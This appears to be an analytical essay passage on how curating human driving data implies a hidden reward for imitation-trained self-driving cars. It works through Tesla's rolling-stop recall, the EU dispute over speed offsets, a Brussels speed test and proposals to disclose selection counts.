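With that correction, optimising the implied reward and imitating the filtered data can produce opposite behaviour. At the amber light where one run in 10,000 ends in a crash, dropping the crash clip implies a reward of minus infinity for crashing. An optimiser given the true odds would never run the light, but a policy cloned from the kept clips still runs it about as often as the human drivers did.

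### One filtered log, many rewards

The implied reward depends on the mix of drivers the developer started with, so nobody can work it out from the filtered log alone. In the example with three kinds of driver, a filtered log of half careful and half ordinary driving implied a penalty of 0.69 for ordinary driving. If the same filtered log had come from a town where 60% of drives are careful and 30% are ordinary, the developer would have kept ordinary drives at twice the rate of careful ones, and the implied reward would favour ordinary driving by 0.69.

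Several rewards fit even when the filter and the original log are both known. The policy stays the same if the developer adds a constant to every drive's reward, or doubles both the rewards and the weight on the KL term. Levine also shows that the baseline's preference for some actions over others can be moved into the reward. The developer could use log p(τ) + log k(τ) as the reward, with a bonus for varied behaviour in place of the KL term, and get the same policy. How much of the resulting behaviour is attributed to the filter, and how much to the drivers, therefore depends partly on how the developer writes the reward.

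A selection rule is consistent with any reward for drives that no human would make, because the KL term already rules them out. A developer who optimises the implied reward directly could therefore get a car that stays parked, since a filter that drops hard braking would accept it.

Developers can't measure a policy's distance from human driving exactly, so they measure its distance from a network that imitates human driving. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues that this is a weaker safeguard. With a Bayesian imitator, which keeps every explanation of the human's behaviour that the data allow, the rule amounts to "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do". In rare situations, such an imitator can rule out few actions, so the penalty may allow strange ones. The paper favours a more pessimistic imitator that asks a human for help when unsure, but getting that help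 would be hard in a moving car.

### Reading the reward off a filter

The implied reward affects a policy's choices only where the filter is more likely to keep clips of some responses to a situation than of others. A developer can find these differences by listing the possible responses to a situation and checking which ones the filter would keep. The table does this for a hypothetical filter that drops every clip with braking above 3 m/s².

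| Situation | Reward 0 | Reward minus infinity |
|---|---|---|
| A child runs out close ahead | Swerving, or hitting the child without braking hard | Braking hard |
| A light turns amber | Driving through, even if it has turned red | Stopping hard |
| A stop sign | Stopping gently, or rolling through | Stopping hard at the line |
| A car ahead on the motorway | Following at any distance and any speed | Braking hard when the car ahead does |
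| A busy roundabout | Waiting for any length of time, or cutting in | Braking hard for a car already on it |

The filter doesn't penalise speeding, tailgating, running red lights, rolling stops, close passes or endless hesitation. In these respects, the policy copies whatever mix of behaviour remains in the log. Li Auto's published criteria have similar gaps. None directly covers a driver who smoothly rolls through stop signs, although the company's subjective evaluations may have caught this.

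When the filter is a neural network or a team of labelers, the developer can't read the rule but can count the clips that pass. Suppose a log has 800 rolling stops and 200 full stops. The filter keeps 720 of the rolling stops (90%) but only 120 of the full stops (60%), because full stops involve more braking. The implied bonus for a rolling stop is then log(0.9/0.6), or 0.41. A policy trained on the kept clips makes rolling stops 86% of the time, compared with 80% without the filter.

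Counting works only for behaviour that someone thought to label. Two trained networks could reveal the rest. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, show that a language model trained on demonstrations also learns an implicit reward for each token. They recover it by comparison with a baseline, and use it to improve the model further. For a driving filter, the natural baseline is a policy trained on the whole log. At each moment, the developer would compute

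log π_kept(a | s) − log π_all(a | s)

for each possible action. At the stop sign this gives +0.07 for rolling through and −0.34 for stopping, which differ by the same 0.41. Searching for the largest differences would show where the filter changes behaviour most, although in rare situations some of them would be training noise.

A filter can imply a reward that nobody intended. *NAVSIM* (2024) filters real driving recordings to find challenging scenes for its benchmark. According to *A Unified Candidate Set with Scene-Adaptive Refinement via Diffusion* (2026), this removes trivial stretches, such as long periods of standing still or driving at constant speed, to avoid wasting training and testing on easy scenes. Removing long waits at red lights does not harm the policy's preferences, because nearly every driver there is waiting.

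At a busy merge, the same kind of filter could favour drivers who push in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 drivers wait a long time and 40 go quickly, and the filter drops three quarters of the long waits as trivial. That leaves 15 drivers who wait and 40 who go, so the policy goes quickly 73% of the time instead of 40%. The implied penalty for waiting is 1.39, the same as for a rolling stop at quarter weight. Counting long waits and quick merges before and after filtering would show whether NAVSIM has this effect.

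Testing on NAVSIM's second version won't necessarily reveal such a reward, because the benchmark doesn't penalise a policy for faults that the recorded human also committed. According to *DriveFuture* (2026), this avoids wrongly penalising policies for labelling errors and necessary manoeuvres. If the test scenes come from the same drivers as the training log, the developer would need to count shared faults separately.

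## Whether curation puts hand-specified values back into imitation

In October 2025 Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy wrote that self-driving cars constantly face small trolley problems, and that Tesla's cars "learn values that are aligned with what humans value" by training on human driving. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* mentions two of these judgements, whether to drive around a puddle and whether to briefly enter an empty oncoming lane.

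The claim is most convincing for judgements like these. Going round a puddle is sensible or silly depending on how deep it looks, how far ahead the driver can see and whether someone on the pavement is about to get soaked. An engineer would struggle to write that down, and most drivers handle it well. But developers don't train on everything people do, and that is where the argument against Elluswamy starts:

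1. A policy that imitates every driver takes its standard of driving from the drivers.
2. Preferring some demonstrations to others requires a standard that the recordings don't contain.
3. The developer supplies that standard.
4. So the values of a curated policy are partly the developer's.

Mobileye's leaders, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, make the same charge about "glue code", the hand-written code that connects a system's networks and makes the decisions they leave open. End-to-end developers say they have none. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz reply in their slides that the glue code has "shifted to offline", meaning that engineers who used to write rules for the car now write them for the training data.

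### A rule in the car and a rule in the data

A filter that drops every rolling stop is a rule that somebody wrote, so to that extent curation does put hand-specified values back into imitation. But a rule programmed into the car, such as "stop at the line", applies at every stop sign the car recognises. A developer who filters the training data instead gives up that guarantee, because the filter only changes which examples the network trains on, and the network may still roll through a junction that looks unlike all of them.

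In return, the developer can choose clips with hindsight. Software in the car has to act on what the cameras have seen so far, whereas a filter can use the rest of the clip and spend a minute on each decision. Mobileye recommends this approach in its slides for producing its own training labels, because the future is known and temporary obstructions matter less. For example, a filter with the next two seconds of video can detect a child stepping out from behind a van and keep the clip of the driver who braked.

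### Every fleet log is already a selection

No developer has recordings of the whole driving population. Tesla has recordings of people who drive Teslas, on the roads where those people live.

Even a random sample of that log depends on a choice about how much each person's driving counts. If clips are drawn by distance, someone who covers 60,000 km a year supplies twelve times as many as someone who covers 5,000. A developer could instead give equal weight to each person or each junction. These choices would produce somewhat different policies, and the recordings provide no basis for choosing among them.

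The volume of data also forces developers to be selective. Elluswamy says Tesla's fleet generates 500 years of driving a day, or 4.4 million hours. The 1.5 million clips that made Tesla's early network work very well contain about as much driving as the fleet records in four minutes at that rate. Elluswamy describes pipelines that pick out the most valuable samples. "Valuable" may mean rare rather than well driven, but selecting rare events still gives extra weight to the people who get into them.

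So the contrast between pure and curated imitation is weaker than the argument suggests. Pure imitation already depended on the developer's choices, so curation can't put them back. It does make those choices deliberate, and usually larger.

### Judgements inside the recordings

Recordings contain more evaluation of driving than the argument allows. Drivers take over when the software does something they dislike, and drop back after following too closely. Other drivers honk at a bad merge, or brake to let someone in. A developer could mark down any manoeuvre that made somebody honk within five seconds, and the standard would then come from road users.

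People also honk at drivers who stop fully at an empty junction or keep to the speed limit when others are in a hurry, so someone has to decide which honks count. Crashes raise the same difficulty, because someone has to decide how much delay is worth accepting to avoid one.

How people drive also differs from the driving they approve of. A man who drives at 44 km/h through a 30 km/h zone may want everyone to do 30 past his own children's school. He may be inattentive, or trust his own reactions more than other people's, so this isn't necessarily hypocrisy. Behaviour cloning learns only how he drives, not how he wants others to drive. In the simulator study, a small group of volunteers preferred a car that drove more defensively than they did, which is some evidence that this difference extends to self-driving cars.

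This counts against the simple form of Elluswamy's claim, because human driving is imperfect evidence of human values. It also counts against his critics, because if most people want drivers to obey a rule that they often break themselves, a developer who filters out the violations may be moving the policy closer to what people value.

### From a rule to a vote

Whether the developer supplies the standard is partly a matter of degree. "Hand-specified" could describe a number in the code or a phrase that a manager says to labelers.

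| Form of the standard | What the developer specifies | What other people supply |
|---|---|---|
| Rule, such as "drop clips with a rolling stop" | The behaviour and how to detect it | How to brake, wait and set off |
| Score fitted to crashes | The events to count and their thresholds | The weights, through crash records |
| Rubric with point deductions | The faults and their cost | Whether a given clip shows a fault |
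| A rater's own judgement | A phrase such as "five-star Uber driver" | Nearly the whole standard |
| A vote on which of two clips is better | The question and the list of voters | The answer |

Further down the table, the developer specifies less by hand, but the choice of people matters more. Suppose a company asks the public how fast a car should go down a narrow street with parked cars on both sides. Commuters and residents would probably give different answers, and the company decides how many of each to ask. A company can also tell the raters it hires to ignore a fault, as some former Tesla labelers say happened with speeding.

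Law is the best candidate for a standard that isn't the developer's. Legislators had some authority to write it, and it applies to every company. But it doesn't cover most of what makes driving good, and a developer still chooses how strictly to apply it. A filter that drops every clip in which a car crosses a solid line would also remove some clips of drivers sensibly steering around a puddle.

### How much a filter decides

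Critics of hand-written driving rules argue that the rules are brittle because engineers can't foresee enough situations. A separate complaint is that a few engineers at a company shouldn't decide how cars treat everyone else on the road.

Curation brings back little of the brittleness of hand-specified values. Keeping half of a set of clips adds about as much information as one yes-or-no answer per clip (in general, log₂ of 1 divided by the share kept). Keeping 3% of drivers, as Li Auto did, adds about five such answers per driver kept, and each driver makes an enormous number of small decisions in a year. Nearly all the detail of how to steer, when to hesitate and how to read a pedestrian still comes from the drivers. Engineers writing a rule-based planner have to specify far more of that detail themselves.

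The complaint about the developer's authority still holds, because a single yes-or-no choice can be important, such as whether a car stops at a red light. A developer who keeps only smooth drivers has specified very little, but may have decided that cars should go through amber lights.

The argument's conclusion therefore holds in a modest form. A curated policy gets most of its skill from drivers and some of its priorities from whoever set the selection standard. How far those priorities are the *developer's* varies from case to case, and differs considerably between stop signs and speed limits.

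### Finding people who stop at stop signs

In early 2022, when engineers still wrote Tesla's planning rules, its software included a deliberate rolling stop. According to NHTSA's recall notice, a car could pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) if it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby and the roads had limits of 30 mph or less. The agency objected, and Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars and disabled the function with a software update.

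Engineers had written the earlier rolling-stop behavior themselves, so they could switch it off. When Tesla later trained a network on recordings of human drivers, the network learned rolling stops from them. According to Musk, the company therefore had to remove rolling stops from its training data.

How hard this is depends on how rare full stops are. Suppose that in 1,000 approaches to a stop sign, 300 drivers meet cross traffic and all of them stop, while 700 find the junction empty and 7 of them stop. A search for full stops returns 307 clips, and 98% of them show a driver waiting for cross traffic. The useful clips are the other 7, in which the driver stops for the sign alone, and they come from 1% of the approaches to an empty junction.

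Collecting 10,000 full stops takes about 1.4 million approaches to stop signs. A fleet of two million cars that each met one stop sign a day would record that many approaches in less than a day. At the same rate, a company with fifty test cars would need decades, and would do better to tell its own drivers to stop fully. Tesla can fix the habit of rolling through stop signs by selecting demonstrations largely because its fleet is so big.

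The rare drivers may also be unusual in other ways. Some will be learner drivers, some will have spotted a police car, and a few will have stopped to look at a phone. If the phone users wait eight seconds before moving off, the policy may learn to wait that long too. Someone has to check for this, which means deciding how long a stop should last.

Still, legislators required the full stop, and a regulator insisted on it against Tesla's wishes before Tesla's staff applied it to the data, so it would be misleading to call it Tesla's value. If the invented figures are even roughly right, the policy now departs from what most drivers do because a public authority overruled them.

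### Driving with the traffic

The law on speed is as clear as the law on stop signs, but a car that obeys it can get in other people's way. Tesla made this argument when it applied to sell its supervised driving software in the European Union. The exemptions it requested included permission to drive at a speed that suits the surrounding traffic "even when this exceeds the detected speed limit."

According to GoAuto (2026), Contextual Max Speed adjusts the car's top speed to the flow of traffic, so nearby drivers set the standard. Speed Offset lets the car's own driver choose a margin above the speed limit, originally up to 50%.

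To support the request, Tesla examined 708 randomly selected samples of European driving in which its software had exceeded the detected speed limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases the car was no faster than the median vehicle around it, and in 99.9% of cases it was no faster than the fastest one. Tesla concludes that the software keeps to the speed of surrounding traffic.

That reading seems reasonable, but the study assumes that surrounding traffic is the right standard, which was the point in dispute. Nearly all the samples meet that standard, though all 708 fail if judged against the speed limit, because the study included only samples in which the car exceeded it. For the same reason, the study can't show how often the software speeds. It does imply that wherever the car was over the limit and no faster than the median, at least half of the vehicles around it were over the limit too.

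A standard taken from traffic varies from place to place. In *Een derde rijdt te hard op 50km-weg*, Bekkers (2026) reports that nearly four in ten motorised road users in the Netherlands break the speed limit, and that drivers comply best on municipal 50 km/h roads. The median Dutch driver therefore obeys the limit. Seminar conclusions published by the Global Road Safety Facility (2023) put the share of drivers who speed on urban roads at 35% to 75%, depending on the country. Where the share is 75%, a policy that copies the median driver routinely speeds.

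There is safety evidence on both sides. According to a report on GlobalAutoRegs, a European Commission researcher presented findings to a United Nations working party that roads with a wider spread of speeds have more crashes, which supports going with the flow. But the researcher also concluded that managing the speed of all vehicles works better than managing only some. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, estimates that cutting average speeds across the EU by 1 km/h would save about 2,000 lives a year.

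The two findings can have opposite implications. If one car in ten drove 10 km/h slower and nobody else reacted, the average speed would fall by 1 km/h but the spread of speeds would grow. Working out the net effect takes crash data, which even careful filtering can't extract from a log of how people drive today.

### A 30 zone in Brussels

Opposition grew through the summer of 2026. Sweden's representative on the EU committee that decides such cases would vote in favour only if Tesla removed the speeding function, a spokesperson told GoAuto. ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), published on 29 September, asked the Commission and member states to reject both speed functions. Tesla defends Speed Offset by saying that the human driver is ultimately in control, InsideEVs reports.

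A few days earlier the Belgian group Johanna.be, which campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, had published a test of about 400 km over three days. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla 'FSD' sped in 55% of Brussels 30 km/h zones* that the software broke the limit in 55% of the 30 km/h zones tested in Brussels, averaging 44 km/h. If a child steps out at a distance where a car doing 30 km/h would just stop in time, a car doing 44 km/h uses up almost all of that distance before the brakes act and hits the child at about 43 km/h.

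The training data may not be to blame for this. Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026) reported that the car's screen often showed a limit of 50 even where the system had recognised the 30 sign. If the car was using 50 as the limit, driving at 44 reflects an error about the road, and its priorities may be fine. But a policy that learned from people who drive at 44 in 30 zones would behave the same way. Comparing the car's speed in zones where the screen was right with its speed in zones where the screen was wrong would help separate the two explanations.

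The test also shows a gap in the 708-sample study, which looked at cases where the car exceeded the limit it had *detected*. If the detected limit is the one on the screen, the sample would not include a car doing 44 in a 30 zone that the screen showed as 50.

Johanna.be is an advocacy group and its test was short, but it also reported that the car was cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists, and often gave way when it didn't have to. Probably nobody wrote a rule for courtesy, so this is modest evidence for Elluswamy's view. But the same policy tried to overtake cyclists on streets where Belgian law forbids it. Tesla's data comes mostly from other countries, where most drivers have no such rule.

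### Ten per cent

On 3 November RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, which had been the first in the EU to approve the software, accepted changes that Tesla had requested. The changes cut the maximum speed offset from 50% to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). The offset now returns to zero whenever the car starts, and the other speed functions are off by default (凤凰网, 2026, *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整*). Germany had made its support conditional on a 10% cap and a new name for the product.

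EU member states are due to vote on 15 December 2026. France at first opposed the system but said on 4 December that it would vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 states, with 65% of the EU's population. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* reports that if the vote fails, the approvals that about a dozen states have already given lapse after six months. It also cites a letter in which the Commission says that all the parties still consider technical changes necessary.

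The new cap is 10% above the speed limit, so it allows 33 km/h in a 30 km/h zone, where the old one allowed 45. It doesn't help if the sign is misread as 50, because it then allows 55.

The ten per cent figure is a hand-specified value that Tesla and several governments negotiated, rather than a product of demonstrations or filtering. It now limits what the policy may do, whatever the policy learned from drivers. At least for speed, a traditional rule fit easily on top of the network, although Tesla had told regulators that the network's method made it incompatible with traditional rule-based regulation.

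The governments could bargain over the cap because they could read it and check a car against it in an afternoon. Germany could hardly have asked Tesla to train on fewer speeding drivers, because its officials would have had no way of knowing whether the company had done so or whether it had made any difference.

### What outsiders know about selection

A rule can at least be stated, even though carmakers keep most of their code secret and thousands of interacting rules can be almost as hard to follow as a network. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a residential road with parked cars, where driving slower protects a child who might run out but is less useful to everyone else. They argue that a company must make its choice visible so that society can influence it through regulation. Mobileye's formula for a safe following distance makes such a choice visible, since anyone can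 put in different braking values and see which drivers it would then count as following too closely.

There is very little public information about selection standards. The public knows about Li Auto's only from an executive's interview, and about Tesla's only from a biography and anonymous former employees.

European approval procedures haven't changed that. Tesla applied under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval regulation, under which regulators judge whether technology that doesn't fit the existing rules is equally safe. The studies Tesla offers as evidence are about how the finished system drives. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, says it doesn't share details of applications because they are commercially sensitive. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that the Dutch approval file is sealed and that Tesla has redacted the explanations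 in its reports on two fatal American crashes.

Publishing data lets outsiders dispute it, even if the dispute changes nobody's mind. Tesla publishes crash statistics, and Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* that independent researchers told Reuters the ones Tesla gave RDW were misleading. RDW rejected the charge, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026). Outsiders can't have a similar dispute about which drivers Tesla copies, because they don't have the data.

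Other laws don't fill the gap. As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to document how they obtained, selected and labelled their training data. Cars are almost entirely exempt because they fall under vehicle approval law, and the documents would go to authorities rather than the public anyway. The Commission must, however, take the Act's data requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA asks questions once something seems to have gone wrong. The UK's draft principle on representative, rule-abiding drivers comes closest, but it applies to safety evidence and not directly to training data.

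If member states vote in December to authorise the software, the Commission must propose changes to the UN regulation on driver assistance, according to ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*. Those changes could include a duty to disclose selection criteria. But ETSC complains that the committee meets behind closed doors and gives outsiders no formal opportunity to suggest such a duty.

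### Disclosure that someone could check

People would learn little from a company's statement that it trains on "good drivers". Publishing the filter might not help either, if the filter is a large neural network or the opinions of two hundred labelers.

Counts would be more useful. The company would report how many clips it had before selection and how many it kept for each of perhaps thirty behaviours, such as making full or rolling stops, exceeding the limit by various margins, passing cyclists at various distances and waiting a long time at merges. Outsiders could then work out what the selection favours, as a developer can for its own filter. Counts reveal no faces or number plates and little about the network's design.

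A regulator could also test the filter without reading it, by running its own clips through it. With a hundred rolling stops and a hundred full stops, it could detect a filter that keeps 90% of the rolling stops and 60% of the full stops, because chance would almost never produce a gap that large. Detecting smaller gaps would require more clips. The regulator would have to keep its clips secret, or a company could tune the filter to them.

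If a company fully discloses how it selects drivers, owners can change how they drive to raise their scores, as Tesla owners did at amber lights. Publishing the counts after training, and giving the exact formula only to the regulator, would avoid most of this.

For common behaviour, a sceptic would be largely right to say that regulators should judge how the car drives and not where it learned to. Johanna.be found speeding in 30 zones without access to Tesla's data, and anyone can stand beside a stop sign and count how often cars stop. Counts of training clips are also an imperfect guide to a finished policy, since later reinforcement learning or a rule such as the speed cap can override what the network learned.

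Road tests work much less well for rare choices. Suppose that once in 100,000 km, a car meets a cyclist and an oncoming lorry on a narrow bridge and has to decide whether to squeeze past or wait. A 400 km test has a 0.4% chance of including such a meeting. A developer with a large fleet may have thousands of clips of it, and may have kept only those in which the driver squeezed past, perhaps because a filter treated waiting as wasted time. Counting how often drivers make each choice in the kept clips would reveal this before the car faced the situation on the road.
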